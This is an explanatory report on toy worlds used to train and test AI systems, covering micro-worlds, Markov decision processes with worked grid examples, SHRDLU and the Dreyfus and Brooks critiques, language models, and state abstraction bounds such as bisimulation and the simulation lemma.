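# Toy worlds for training and testing AI systems

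## What a toy world is

A toy world is a small artificial environment, with rules that its makers know and control, in which researchers train or test an AI system. It may be a simulated table of coloured blocks, a maze of a few dozen squares, an online shop with invented goods, or a village whose residents are all programs. Researchers usually use it to learn about a richer setting, called the target environment, such as a kitchen, a road or the real internet. The main question is what behaviour in the toy world shows about behaviour in the target environment. This is hard to answer, partly because a toy world is a deliberately inaccurate model of its target.

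### Micro-worlds and the engineer's fairy-tale

The classic defence of deliberately misdescribing things comes from *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970), a December 1970 funding proposal to the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Minsky and Papert used "toy" as a mild insult for puzzles, games and other problems that need little or no contact with the rest of reality. Programs already did well on these by human standards, but they hardly approached the competence of a small child on tasks that required some understanding of space, time, economics or people's desires.

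Their remedy was to build up a collection of what they called micro-worlds. A micro-world is a model of a small domain, a "fairyland" so simplified that nearly every statement about it would be "literally false if asserted about the real world". They still thought such models were indispensable, and used a story about an engineer to explain why.

The engineer starts his analysis of a physical system with a fairy-tale in which the parts are perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and every force obeys Hooke's law (a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched). He solves the equations and finds that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at one particular frequency, which no real system does. He has seen this kind of absurdity before, and takes it as a sign that the real system has an interesting resonance at or near that frequency. So he makes a new model that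 includes damping and coupling between the parts, and studies it only near that frequency. He knows the new model is probably bad at frequencies far away, because it still assumes rigid parts, but he judges that this does no harm in the band he is studying. He solves the new equations and finds two finite resonances close together, of opposite phase, which explain the infinity in the first model.

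Elementary mechanics has a simpler example of this sort of infinity, in which the motion becomes infinite rather than the resistance. Suppose a force F pushes a mass m back and forth at frequency ω on a spring of stiffness k. Without friction, the size of the swing is F / |k − mω²|, and at ω = √(k/m) the formula divides by zero. With a friction term c, the swing is F / √((k − mω²)² + (cω)²), which at the same frequency is F / (cω). This is large if friction is small, but finite. The frictionless model is badly wrong about the size of the swing at this frequency, but it correctly predicts that the largest swings occur near it when friction is small.

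Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, retold the story a year later and gave the engineer's models names. He begins with a plan called ULTRASIMPLE, uses what he knows about how it misbehaves to choose another plan, LINEAR, and later perhaps turns to NONLINEAR or INELASTIC. This version shows more clearly that the useful knowledge comes from the engineer. Nothing in the frictionless model indicates that its infinity stands for a resonance. He knows this from experience with many earlier systems, and he also judges that rigidity is a harmless assumption here. Someone who runs an AI system in a small world needs the same kind of knowledge and judgement but often has neither, since nobody may yet know which simplifications matter for the behaviour in question.

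Minsky and Papert's micro-world was primarily a body of knowledge, a model that an engineer carries in his head without changing reality. A toy world, as the term is used here, is an environment that an agent acts in and that responds. The blocks world, which the 1971 report introduces at its end, fits both descriptions. It contains only blocks, wedges and pyramids, so a program such as Terry Winograd's SHRDLU can have a model of its whole surroundings. Psychologists have also borrowed the word. *Microworld Experimentation with Teams* (Cooke and Gorman, 2013) uses "microworlds" and "scaled worlds" for test beds that simulate a team's task so that researchers can study the team.

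### Agents, rewards and a corridor of five cells

Most later work on toy worlds uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving a score. In the standard account, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and the calculation that produces its score are both part of its environment.

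After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. Formally, the policy gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning methods use experience to change the policy so that the expected return increases.

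The formal description of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states,
- a set of actions,
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after a given action in a given state,
- rewards, and
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which fixes how much less a later reward counts.

Sutton and Barto combine the transitions and rewards in one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

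A corridor of five cells is about the smallest useful MDP. The agent starts in cell 1, and a coin lies in cell 5. The agent can step left or right, and a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Nothing in this world is random, so each probability is 0 or 1. For example, p(3, 0 | 2, right) = 1 and p(5, 1 | 4, right) = 1.

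An agent that always steps right collects the rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1. The reward for the first move counts in full, the second counts 0.9 times, the third 0.9² and the fourth 0.9³, so the return is

G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729.

One wasted step at the wall would lower this to 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so the discount favors faster routes without a separate rule for speed. From cell 2 the same policy earns 0.81, from cell 3 it earns 0.9, and from cell 4 it earns 1. Each of these values equals the reward for the next move plus 0.9 times the value of the next cell. The general form of this relation is the Bellman equation, and many learning methods work by adjusting a table of estimates to satisfy it.

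Q-learning is one of them. Suppose the agent keeps two numbers for each cell, one for stepping left and one for stepping right, all starting at 0, and moves at random. After each move, it replaces the number for that move with the reward it got plus 0.9 times the larger of the two numbers in the cell it reached. (If outcomes were partly random, it would shift the old number only part of the way.) Nothing changes until the agent first reaches the coin, when "right in cell 4" becomes 1. The next time it steps right from cell 3, the number for that move becomes 0.9. Later moves update the earlier cells in the same way, until "right in cell 1" reaches 0.729. The agent can then stop moving at random and choose the move with the higher number in each cell.

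The corridor is also small enough to calculate a bad policy's expected return by hand. An agent that moves left or right with equal probability in every cell has an expected return of about 0.27 from cell 1. There are sixteen policies that fix one direction for each of the first four cells, and only the one that always moves right gets from cell 1 to the coin.

Sutton and Barto describe a somewhat larger world, a five-by-five grid, again with a discount of 0.9. Any move out of square A earns a reward of 10, any move out of square B earns 5, and bumping into the edge carries a penalty of 1. For an agent that moves at random, A is worth only 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because leaving it puts the agent where it will probably hit the edge. B is worth 5.3, more than its immediate reward, because leaving it puts the agent within reach of further rewards. Grids like this remain in use.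 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial that runs from first principles to present-day reasoning models, uses a five-by-five grid with optional walls as its first coding example and tests five classic methods on it, including Q-learning.

### What designers leave out

*Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, lists ten dimensions along which an agent's situation can be simple or complex. When most of them are set to their simplest value, deciding what to do becomes a matter of finding a path through a graph of states. The corridor is an example, except that a learning agent has to discover the graph for itself. Toy worlds are usually simple along a few of these dimensions, and the designer sets each one separately.

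The most obvious simplification in a toy world is that it has fewer states. Thirty facts that can each be true or false have 1,073,741,824 possible combinations. *Learning to Undo* (2025) tests a learning method on two much smaller worlds that have been standard exercises for years. Taxi has 500 states: 25 positions for the taxi, times 5 places where the passenger can be, times 4 destinations. Cliff Walking is a grid of 4 squares by 12 in which each step carries a penalty of 1. Stepping off the cliff along the bottom edge carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start.

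A toy world can also be made simpler by letting the agent see everything in it. In the corridor, the agent knows which cell it is in, and there is nothing else to know. The wumpus world, a textbook example set in a cave of sixteen squares, is hardly bigger but hides its dangers. The agent feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the monster, and it has to infer which square is deadly. *Agent Design Space* suggests that this kind of uncertainty probably does more than anything else on the list to make reasoning hard, so two worlds with the same small number of squares may differ greatly in difficulty.

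Many mazes contain no other agents. Where a designer includes them, they may follow a script, like a guard who walks the same round whatever the player does, and the player can then treat them as part of the environment. Agents that reason about one another, and may cooperate or deceive, pose a different and much harder problem. Designers also shorten the task. A run in the corridor takes four moves if all goes well, and then everything returns to its starting position, which seldom happens in a job or a household.

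The last simplification is that nothing from outside the rules can intervene. The ten dimensions don't list it separately, and it may be the easiest to overlook. In the corridor, nobody moves the coin, cuts the power or offers the agent a better deal, because the function p covers everything that can happen there. A designer can add an off switch and a person who presses it, but pressing it then becomes one more event in the rules, with its own probability. An agent on a hospital ward or the open web, by contrast, meets events that no designer listed.

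### Why researchers use them

The most obvious reasons to use a toy world are cost and speed. Training may take many thousands of runs, and live online services charge for use, limit the rate of requests and sometimes break down, as *C-World* (2026), a system for creating practice environments, points out. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of a web research agent first try out training methods in a local simulation, which is stable, fast and cheap and lets them trace what caused a result. They then use the methods that work for the final training in the real environment, where the feedback is the most authentic.

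Repeatability matters as much when the aim is to test something. With the same random seed (the number that sets off a program's chance events), another laboratory can rebuild the same world and reproduce the same chance events. Toy worlds may also come with known correct answers. In Cliff Walking the best possible score is −13, for one step up, eleven across and one down, so an agent that scores −17 has lost exactly 4 points to bad decisions. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) extends this to harder control problems by generating each environment together with an explicit best solution. Anyone who repeats the experiment can check the reported scores and whether the environment itself satisfies the Bellman equation. Mistakes are also harmless. An agent that learns by trial has to walk off the cliff a few times, but in a grid this only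 lowers its score. None of these advantages affects validity, meaning whether the result also holds for the target environment.

### Neighbouring things and hard cases

A fixed set of exam questions is also small, artificial and under its makers' control, but it is not a world, because the answer to one question has no effect on the next. In an MDP, actions change later situations and therefore later rewards. Sutton and Barto note that if actions affected only the immediate reward, an agent could do perfectly well by looking one step ahead. That is enough for a question set, but in the corridor such an agent could not tell whether left or right was better until it stood next to the coin.

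The builder of a high-fidelity simulator wants it to match one particular system and treats each mismatch as a fault to fix, whereas the designer of a toy world introduces most of the mismatches deliberately. Stoffregen, Bardy and colleagues (2003) argued in *On the nature and evaluation of fidelity in virtual environments* that simulation in the strict sense of duplication is essentially impossible, because what a user sees and feels in a simulator is almost never identical to what the real system provides. Simulators and toy worlds therefore differ in degree and intent, and some environments are borderline cases.

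Companies build commercial games to entertain. Researchers have often used these games as environments, but a company owns the rules, the code may run to millions of lines, and playing requires many abilities at once. The more of a game's rules researchers can read and change, the closer it is to a toy world.

A world model, here meaning a neural network that has learned to predict what an environment would return after an action, meets only part of the definition of a toy world. It is artificial, and its makers can steer it, but they do not fully know its rules. Several groups now train agents inside such models. *C-World* has a component of this kind. When an agent calls a tool, for example to look something up in a calendar, the component generates a realistic reply without a real calendar and consults a log of the session to keep its replies consistent. *Agent-World* (2026) contrasts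 two ways of producing practice environments automatically and in large numbers. In one, a language model simulates the environment's replies. The other generates sandboxes that run on ordinary programs and databases, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Someone can read the rules of such a sandbox, but the rules of a learned model are whatever the network produces, and they may drift. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains agents inside a learned simulator, reports that fidelity degrades unless the simulator starts from a sufficiently detailed description of the initial state. Toy worlds are useful for checking how far a learned model departs from the correct rules. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) has language models simulate small square grids, where a few lines of ordinary code give the correct next position but language models have difficulty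 with the coordinates and boundaries.

Whether chess is a small world depends on what "small" means. Its rules fit on a page, everyone knows them, and nothing outside the board counts, yet it has far more positions than any computer could list. In 1971, Minsky and Papert put chess programs among the "logically deep but epistemologically narrow" bodies of knowledge, since one can think about the game for a lifetime without needing to know anything about people or weather. It seems best to let "small" refer to that narrowness rather than to the number of positions. Chess then qualifies as a toy world, but only for a researcher who uses it to study something else, such as planning, because someone who just wants a strong chess program has no further target environment. Chess also lacks a convenience that toy worlds usually have, because nobody has proved which move is best in most positions.

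A full flight simulator is not a toy world. Its makers know and control the rules, but they built it to reproduce a particular aircraft as closely as they could, to train pilots who will go on to fly it. A program that reduces an aeroplane to a point with a height and a speed would be a toy world.

A mock web shop qualifies as a toy world, even if it looks exactly like a real one, because researchers control its contents. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that builds practice applications for agents that operate computers, explains that logins, rate limits and changing content prevent researchers from putting a real website into a chosen condition, inspecting its inner state or resetting it. A mock application allows all three. In the project's mail program, the researchers keep the interface and code the same but load different messages, labels and unread counts, and each set of data makes different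 tasks possible. In a mock shop, a researcher could stock three kettles, one of them mislabelled, and then check the database to see which one the agent bought.

"Pocket universe" has no settled technical meaning in AI. Cosmologists use it for separate regions that an inflating universe may produce. The phrase appeared earlier in science fiction, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *pocket universe* entry quotes a magazine reader using it in 1947. In the narrow sense preferred in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *pocket universe* entry, the characters at first take their world to be the whole world. This report uses the term in a similar way, for a closed simulated world whose inhabitants get no information from outside it. An example is the "simbox" (simulation sandbox) that *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes for testing alignment. A pocket universe can be large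 or small, because the term describes what the inhabitants can know. A mock shop staffed by an ordinary language model is not a pocket universe, because the model has already learned about the outside world from its training text.

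## The blocks world and the dispute over combining microworlds

Minsky and Papert hoped that a collection of small models would eventually add up to common sense. In the dissertation *Android Linguistics*, Donahue (2021) traces their idea of the microworld to two student projects at MIT. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU conversed about a table of toy blocks and did very well in that small domain. Eugene Charniak tried to make a computer understand stories for young children, but found it hard to say where his domain stopped.

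### How SHRDLU carried out a command

SHRDLU's world was a simulated table with a box, some blocks and pyramids, and a robot arm that could move them. A person typed in English, and the program typed its answers and showed the scene on a screen. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explained that people draw on all sorts of knowledge to understand a sentence, even the custom that whoever invites someone to the movies pays. Nobody could give a program all of this knowledge, but a program with none of it could not really use language. So he gave SHRDLU deep knowledge of "a tiny bit of the world".

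Part of this knowledge was a list of facts: B1 is a block, B1 is red, B1 supports B2. The rest was procedures. To clear off a block, for example, the program checked whether anything rested on it, got rid of whatever it found, and checked again until the block was bare.

Suppose a person types "grasp the red cube" while the arm is holding something else. The parser, which works out the grammar, finds a verb followed by a description of an object. The word "the" indicates that the speaker has one particular object in mind, so the program has to find it. It turns "red cube" into a short search for something that is a block, is red and has equal sides. If only B1 fits, the sentence becomes a goal, to grasp B1. (When a user typed "grasp the pyramid" and there were three pyramids, the program answered that it didn't understand which one he meant.)

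Next comes the planning. The program checks that B1 is an object it can move and that the hand isn't already holding it. It finds that the hand is holding another object, B2, and sets itself the subgoal of getting rid of B2. This calls up a procedure for putting things on the table, which looks for an empty place. A further procedure works out where the hand has to go, and the last one moves it. In Winograd's worked example, five goals are active at this moment, and each serves the one above it:

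1. Grasp B1.
2. Get rid of B2.
3. Put B2 on the table.
4. Put B2 at position (453, 201, 0).
5. Move the hand to (553, 301, 100).

SHRDLU kept parts of this structure in memory and used them to answer questions about its own actions. It answered "why" with the goal one level up, and "how" with the subgoals directly below. In the published dialogue, the user asks why it picked up a green pyramid and then keeps asking why. SHRDLU answers that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, then to clear the red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build a stack, and finally "because you asked me to".

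The parser and the rest of the program worked at the same time, so the program could use facts about the table to resolve grammatical ambiguities. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. The parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of an object. The program checked the facts and found no such pyramid, so the parser went back, took "the blue pyramid" as the object, and read "on the block in the box" as the destination.

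This trick depends on the list of facts being complete. If the list contains no blue pyramid on a block, then there isn't one. A complete list also let SHRDLU contradict its user. When the user said there had been five blocks to the left of the box, it answered that there were only four and named them. It had no facts of its own about who owned which block, so it accepted whatever the user typed about ownership. Most subjects outside the blocks world are more like ownership, because no one has a complete list of the facts. A newspaper reader can't reject the phrase "the man in the grey coat" just because he has never heard of the man. One of SHRDLU's most impressive abilities therefore relied on a property of its toy world that ordinary conversation, the target environment, doesn't have.

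The dialogue is also weaker evidence than it looks. Winograd warned that a program may succeed because its author chose the problem carefully. In a 1991 interview, he recalled that he had worked through the dialogue line by line, and that a question from outside it had only some chance of getting an answer. The dialogue shows that the mechanism could handle these sentences, but not how often it could handle new ones, even about blocks.

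### Janet's piggy bank

Winograd knew his program could not handle sentences like "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, but the bottle if he has just asked for the furniture polish. Grammar doesn't settle which he means, so a listener has to know what people do with tools and polish, and guess what the speaker means.

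Charniak (1972) studied this kind of understanding in *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*. In one of his examples, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. Presumably she hopes he will give them up, but the story doesn't include this motive. Charniak's model was meant to work out why she said this by relating each line to knowledge about the world, and by generating and answering its own questions along the way. *Infants in Children Stories*, an MIT memo that cites his thesis, describes "base" routines, which hold general knowledge, and routines called "demons", which hold information from the context and can help decide what a pronoun refers to.

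In another of Charniak's stories, which Donahue quotes, Janet needs money. She gets her piggy bank and shakes it, and finally she gets a nickel. According to Charniak, many readers are surprised to discover that the nickel coming out of the bank is never mentioned in the story. They have supplied this step themselves, so Charniak tried to write down what they must know to do so. Piggy banks are usually bigger than a doorknob and smaller than a bread box. Children keep money in them. You hold the bank and shake it, preferably upside down. If nothing rattles, it is usually empty. If something rattles, it is presumably money, and once the money comes out, the person shaking the bank has it.

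The piggy bank story is only four lines long, but one could keep adding to the list of facts needed to understand it. The rattle might be a button, for example, or the bank might belong to Janet's brother. One can list all the facts about the table of blocks, but the story requires the same knowledge that children use everywhere else, which has no clear limit. Charniak recognized this, writing that a child's knowledge "is not there only to enable him to read stories".

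### The claim that microworlds could be joined

In the 1971 report, Minsky and Papert wrote that they wanted bodies of knowledge for several micro-worlds, "ultimately to learn how to knit them together". They didn't think this would be easy, because the common sense needed to get to the airport or change a tyre could fill a small book, and each new area would fill another catalogue.

But they expected this to get easier once a system had enough knowledge, because it could then understand many new problems with just a few more pieces of information. They warned against expecting this before the system had about the breadth of knowledge that a child acquires in elementary school. This makes their claim about combining microworlds more definite than a general hope, since it implies that adding another domain will eventually take less work. Their laboratory also planned to move beyond the blocks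 world. The headings of the *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* include vision outside the blocks world, more powerful problem-solving with SHRDLU, and understanding stories.

The closest thing to a large test of combining microworlds was Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in the 1980s, and it has run for decades. As it grew, its programmers divided the knowledge into "micro-theories". Donahue regards Cyc as an extension of the microworlds programme, and reports that both researchers and critics came to consider it a failure. That is some evidence against the expected savings, but it doesn't show whether the plan was impossible or merely too much work. People can type in only so many facts, and a project without enough people to do so would look much the same from outside as one that could never have succeeded.

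### Why the Dreyfuses thought it was impossible

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, held that more work would not help. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 article in the journal *Daedalus*, distinguished a "universe" from a "world". Their argument can be set out like this:

1. A set of interrelated facts makes a universe. A world, such as the world of business or of the theatre, is an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices, against which what people do makes sense.
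2. These local worlds are elaborations of the one everyday world that people share. They presuppose it, and are not separate parts out of which someone could build it.
3. Microworlds are isolated domains of facts without this background.
4. So there is no way to combine and extend microworlds until they amount to the everyday world.

The Dreyfuses accepted that combining simple models works in physics. Physicists often model a simple, isolated system, make the model more complicated, and then join it to models of other things. This presumably works because everything they study obeys lawlike relations between the same basic elements. Minsky and Papert's story of the engineer and his resonance therefore comes from a subject where both sides thought the method worked. They disagreed about whether it would also work for common sense.

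The blocks world may be more than a set of facts, since SHRDLU did have purposes of a kind. Every movement served a goal, and the program could name the goal. But its chain of reasons ended with the user's request. It had no information about why anyone would want a stack of blocks, whereas a reader of Charniak's story assumes without thinking that Janet wants the money for something. A defender of microworlds could reply that this is one more fact to add, and that the background is just a very large system of facts. The philosopher Edmund Husserl thought so too. The Dreyfuses point out that he spent twenty-five years trying to spell out such a system and ended up calling it an "infinite task". This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove the defender wrong, because the background could still be a system of facts even if no one could finish listing them.

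The Dreyfuses' better argument is that common sense may consist not of facts but of know-how, meaning knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years might learn typical cases and how to respond to them without any theory of liquids. Winograd had already moved partly away from plain facts by writing much of SHRDLU's knowledge as procedures. The program answered that it didn't know whether a pyramid could support a pyramid, but when told to stack two, it tried and failed. The Dreyfuses didn't count procedural rules as know-how, however, and if they were right about common sense, hand-written rules were the wrong way to get it, whether in one big domain or many small ones.

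The claim that local worlds presuppose the everyday world is convincing for the theatre. Nobody could make sense of a theatre ticket without some idea of money, evenings out and sitting quietly in the dark. Chess is a harder case, because a program can beat a grandmaster without knowing anything about everyday life. The Dreyfuses could answer that such a program is not really in the world of chess, where people get bored, resign out of pride, or let a child win. That seems fair, but the claim is then about what an activity means to the people who take part in it, and a researcher who only wants good play has no reason to object to it or worry about it.

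The argument is weakest where it infers from presupposition that microworlds cannot be combined. Each entry in a dictionary presupposes many others, yet people write dictionaries, and learners learn a language by revising rough guesses about many words at once. The argument does rule out finishing each microworld separately and then adding it, unchanged, to the others. Winograd's example of "pick up" shows why. For one block, it means to grasp the block and raise the hand. In "pick up all of your toys", it means to put them away. If the blocks world is joined to one with schools, the phrase can also mean to collect a child or to learn some French. Someone must rewrite the old domains each time a new one is added, so the work of adding a domain might well increase, where Minsky and Papert expected it to decrease.

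Winograd, who created SHRDLU, wrote as early as 1973 that the meaning of a concept depends on its connections with all the other concepts in the model. But he also wrote of the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge, and he seems to have held both views at once. The Dreyfuses, who present microworld researchers as heirs to a long tradition of looking for the atoms of thought, could quote him in support.

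### A reply written seventeen years earlier

Minsky and Papert's 1971 report contains an answer to an article published later, in 1988. Their engineer replaces his frictionless model with a better one instead of adding the two together. On this view, a microworld is a first guess to be discarded later. Minsky and Papert wanted the "simple-minded solutions" of small models to serve as plans for more sophisticated systems. They thought a central problem for AI was how to use such models without being misled by the fact that they are false.

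The Dreyfuses' argument doesn't apply to this method, since nobody using it is trying to make a whole out of the parts. But it does apply to the sense of which model to try next, which the method requires. Minsky and Papert called this sense a kind of knowledge and hoped to put it into a program. The Dreyfuses would probably have called it know-how and said that it can't be written down. So the reply works as a defence of researchers who use toy worlds as tools, as long as they have that judgement themselves. It leaves open whether a machine could get from the blocks world to ordinary life by the same method.

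Winograd came to doubt the approach he had taken in SHRDLU. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), given in Tokyo, he said that he would already do much of the program very differently, and that a program to translate newspapers would need all the varied knowledge a human translator uses. By 1988, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he had "lost faith" in AI and was teaching Heidegger in his computer science course at Stanford. He stressed how hard it was to formalise the common-sense background that determines which goals and strategies matter in a situation. The Dreyfuses were hardly neutral, but Donahue also writes that Winograd abandoned the project and declared its methods inadequate. Winograd knew the program better than anyone and had reason to defend it, so his opinion deserves weight. But it concerned knowledge that people formalise by hand, and it does not settle what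 a machine might learn for itself.

### Brooks and the work already done

Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, had a different complaint, which was that researchers did the difficult part of a problem before giving it to the program. He made this case most fully in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), and had defended a similar approach in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). His example was a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas just out of reach. Researchers gave this problem to a planning program as a few symbols for the person, the chair and the bananas, plus the fact that people can stand on chairs, never as a photograph of the room. Brooks argued that they had already picked out the three things in the room that mattered and the one property of chairs that would help, so the program only had to search.

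This objection would hold even if the Dreyfuses were wrong and all the microworlds fitted together perfectly, because the combined program would still depend on someone to describe each situation for it. SHRDLU, for example, had no camera. Winograd told it that B1 was red, and he decided that colour, shape, size and support were what mattered about a block. He himself called the model a symbolic description that abstracted the aspects of the world relevant to working with the blocks and talking about them.

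Brooks's charge is less fair to the MIT group as a whole, because others there worked on getting a computer to find solid objects in a picture, which is part of the work he accused the field of skipping. But they too used blocks, with flat faces and straight edges, and a method that finds such edges may be useless on a curved object such as a banana. Brooks's remedy was to build complete robots, however simple, and run them in ordinary rooms, so that no designer could remove the difficulties beforehand. This protects against one kind of self-deception but gives up most of the advantages of a toy world, such as easy repetition and known correct answers.

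### What language models change

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and they have picked up a great deal of what Charniak tried to list. Asked about Janet's nickel, a current model will say that it probably came out of the piggy bank, and can explain why it helps to hold the bank upside down. The story is old and well known, so a fair test would use a new one, but models answer this kind of question about newly written stories too. (Whether they can also plan reliably with a table of blocks is a separate question.)

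Language models have most clearly undermined some of the doubts raised in 1971 and 1972. Minsky and Papert did not believe that anyone could dump common sense into a massive database without organising it, and did not see how "embedding it in a uniformly structured network would do much good". A language model is a fairly uniform network, and nobody sorts its training text into micro-worlds first. They could reply that training creates the organisation inside the network. That may well be right, but nobody had to design that organisation. Charniak worried that a program could learn only what its text contained, and that his stories left out the important part. This is true of any single story, but among millions of documents, some mention that coins rattle in a piggy bank and others that they are hard to get out.

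The development of language models fits the Dreyfuses' view better. Nobody built a language model by completing a blocks world, a shop world and a story world and then joining them, so the models are not evidence that the combination plan would have worked. The order in which they learn also resembles the one the Dreyfuses described, with a broad background first and special tasks afterwards. Some projects now train language models in hundreds of small generated environments, which combines toy worlds in a sense, but the models already have the shared background when this training begins. The Dreyfuses had also said in 1988 that neural network research was a viable option again.

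The models do refute a stronger claim than the 1988 article makes, namely that a machine can't acquire everyday knowledge without growing up among people and things. It can, at least for answering questions. A follower of the Dreyfuses may correctly object that the model borrowed its understanding from the people who wrote the text, who already shared the everyday world, but this doesn't make its ability any smaller. The objection has more force for skills like pouring and gripping, since a description of how to carry a full cup is not much help to a robot that has never carried one.

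Brooks's objection needs some revision for today's models. A person who describes a room to a language model has already picked out the chair and the bananas, just as the designers of planning problems did, and the words themselves carry abstractions that earlier speakers worked out. Models that accept photographs can do much of this work themselves, so researchers can now pose Brooks's problem with a photograph, the form he said nobody used. Many toy worlds still give the agent a list of named objects and permitted actions. A high score in such a world is evidence that the agent chooses well among the options it is given, but only weak evidence that it would find those options itself in a real kitchen.

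## When a small world can stand in for a large one

Under strict conditions, one can prove that an agent earns exactly as much reward in a small world as in a large one. The proof requires an abstraction, a mapping that merges many states of the large world into one state of the small world. It holds only if the merged states do not differ in ways that affect the agent's reward.

### Merging rooms

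Suppose a robot lives in a house with four rooms. A hall opens onto a left bedroom, a right bedroom and, straight ahead, a kitchen with a charger. On each step, the robot can go left, right, forward or back, or plug itself in. From the hall, going left, right or forward takes it to the room in that direction. From any other room, going back returns it to the hall. Every other action leaves it where it is. The robot earns a reward of 1 on each step that it plugs itself in at the charger, and 0 on every other step. The discount factor is 0.9, as in the corridor.

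A designer could build a smaller house in which the two bedrooms are a single state. The technical term for an exact merger of this kind is bisimulation. By the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states may be merged if, for every action,

- both give the same immediate reward, r(s, a) = r(s′, a), and
- both lead to each merged state C with the same total probability, Σ P(u | s, a) = Σ P(u | s′, a), where the sums run over the original states u inside C.

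The bedrooms meet both conditions. Nothing the robot does in either room earns a reward, and "back" leads to the hall from both. If the robot tries to go forward, it stays in whichever bedroom it is in. The two bedrooms are different rooms but the same merged state, which is all the second condition requires.

From either bedroom, the best plan is to go back, then forward, then plug in forever. Plugging in forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10, but it starts two steps late, so the plan is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The answer is the same in the three-state house. Bad policies are also worth the same in both houses, as long as they treat the two bedrooms alike.

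If the charger is moved to the left bedroom, plugging in earns 1 there and 0 in the right bedroom, but the merged bedroom can have only one reward. If the designer uses the average, 0.5, a robot that stays in a bedroom and plugs itself in will earn 5 in the small house. In the large house, it will earn 10 in the left bedroom and 0 in the right. The small house also omits the only decision that matters, whether to turn left or right in the hall. The rooms and doors are the same as before, so whether an abstraction is exact depends on the reward.

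The second condition can fail by itself. If the charger is back in the kitchen but the door of the left bedroom sticks half the time, the rewards in the two bedrooms still match, but "back" leads to the hall with probability 1 from the right and 0.5 from the left. The right bedroom is still worth 8.1, while the left is worth only about 7.4. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that both conditions are necessary. If a merger breaks either one, then for some assignment of values to the merged states, a single Bellman update gives different answers for two states that were merged together.

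*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a more everyday example, an abstraction of a room that tracks where the dishes are and how dirty they are but ignores the wallpaper. This would suit a robot that washes dishes but not one that hangs wallpaper. If the designer leaves out rewards, even a small world with only one state qualifies as a stand-in, because every action leads to that state with probability 1. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that this can happen in practice, because a network that learns only to predict its own summary of the next state may summarise every state as 0.

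The designer can also preserve things other than rewards. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) defines bisimulation so that merged states must agree on rewards, on labels attached to the states, or on both. Labels are important for testing an agent because many safety tests look for behaviour that the reward does not measure. Suppose the charger is in the kitchen, the doors work, and the owner wants to know whether the robot ever enters the left bedroom, where a guest is asleep. Merging the bedrooms preserves the return of every policy that treats them alike, but the merged model no longer shows which bedroom the robot entered.

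Even an exact abstraction's guarantee covers only policies that ignore the differences between merged states, and a trained network may not ignore them. For example, a robot trained in a house with bare walls has never had to ignore wallpaper, and may act strangely when it first sees some.

### Worlds that are slightly wrong

Few toy worlds match their targets exactly. For approximate matches, the standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how agents should explore. It bounds how much a policy's expected return can differ between two worlds with the same states, actions and discount factor.

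The lemma uses two measures of error. The reward error e is the largest difference between the two worlds' rewards for any state and action. The transition error d is the largest L1 distance between their next-state probabilities for any state and action, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. Suppose the bedroom door always opens in the toy world but sticks once in 200 tries in the real house. The probabilities of reaching the hall and of staying put are then each off by 0.005, so d = 0.01, which is twice the probability that the toy world assigns to the wrong next state.

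If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the value of any policy differs between the two worlds by at most

e / (1 − γ) + γdR / (2(1 − γ)²).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version for transition errors by writing the difference in value as a discounted sum of one-step errors. The same idea explains both terms of the formula.

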